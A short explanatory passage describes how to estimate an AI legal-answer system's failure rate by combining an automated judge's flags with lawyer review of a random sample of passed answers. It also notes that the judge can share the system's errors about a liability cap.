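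In the example of 1,000 answers, the lawyers would read about 88 flagged answers and find 40 real failures. The other ten failures are among the roughly 912 answers that the judge passed, and a random 200 of those would contain about two. Scaling those two up to all 912 and adding the 40 gives an estimate close to the true 5%, with a margin of about 1.8 points. Labelling the same number of answers at random, without a judge, would give a margin of about 2.5 points. This method also needs no correction formula, because the estimate is calculated from the lawyers' labels rather than the judge's.

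Each failed answer in the sample of passed answers represents between four and five in the full set. If both failed answers applied the cap in clause 14.2 to a data breach, the judge probably made the same mistake as the system, and the lawyers should read every remaining answer about liability.
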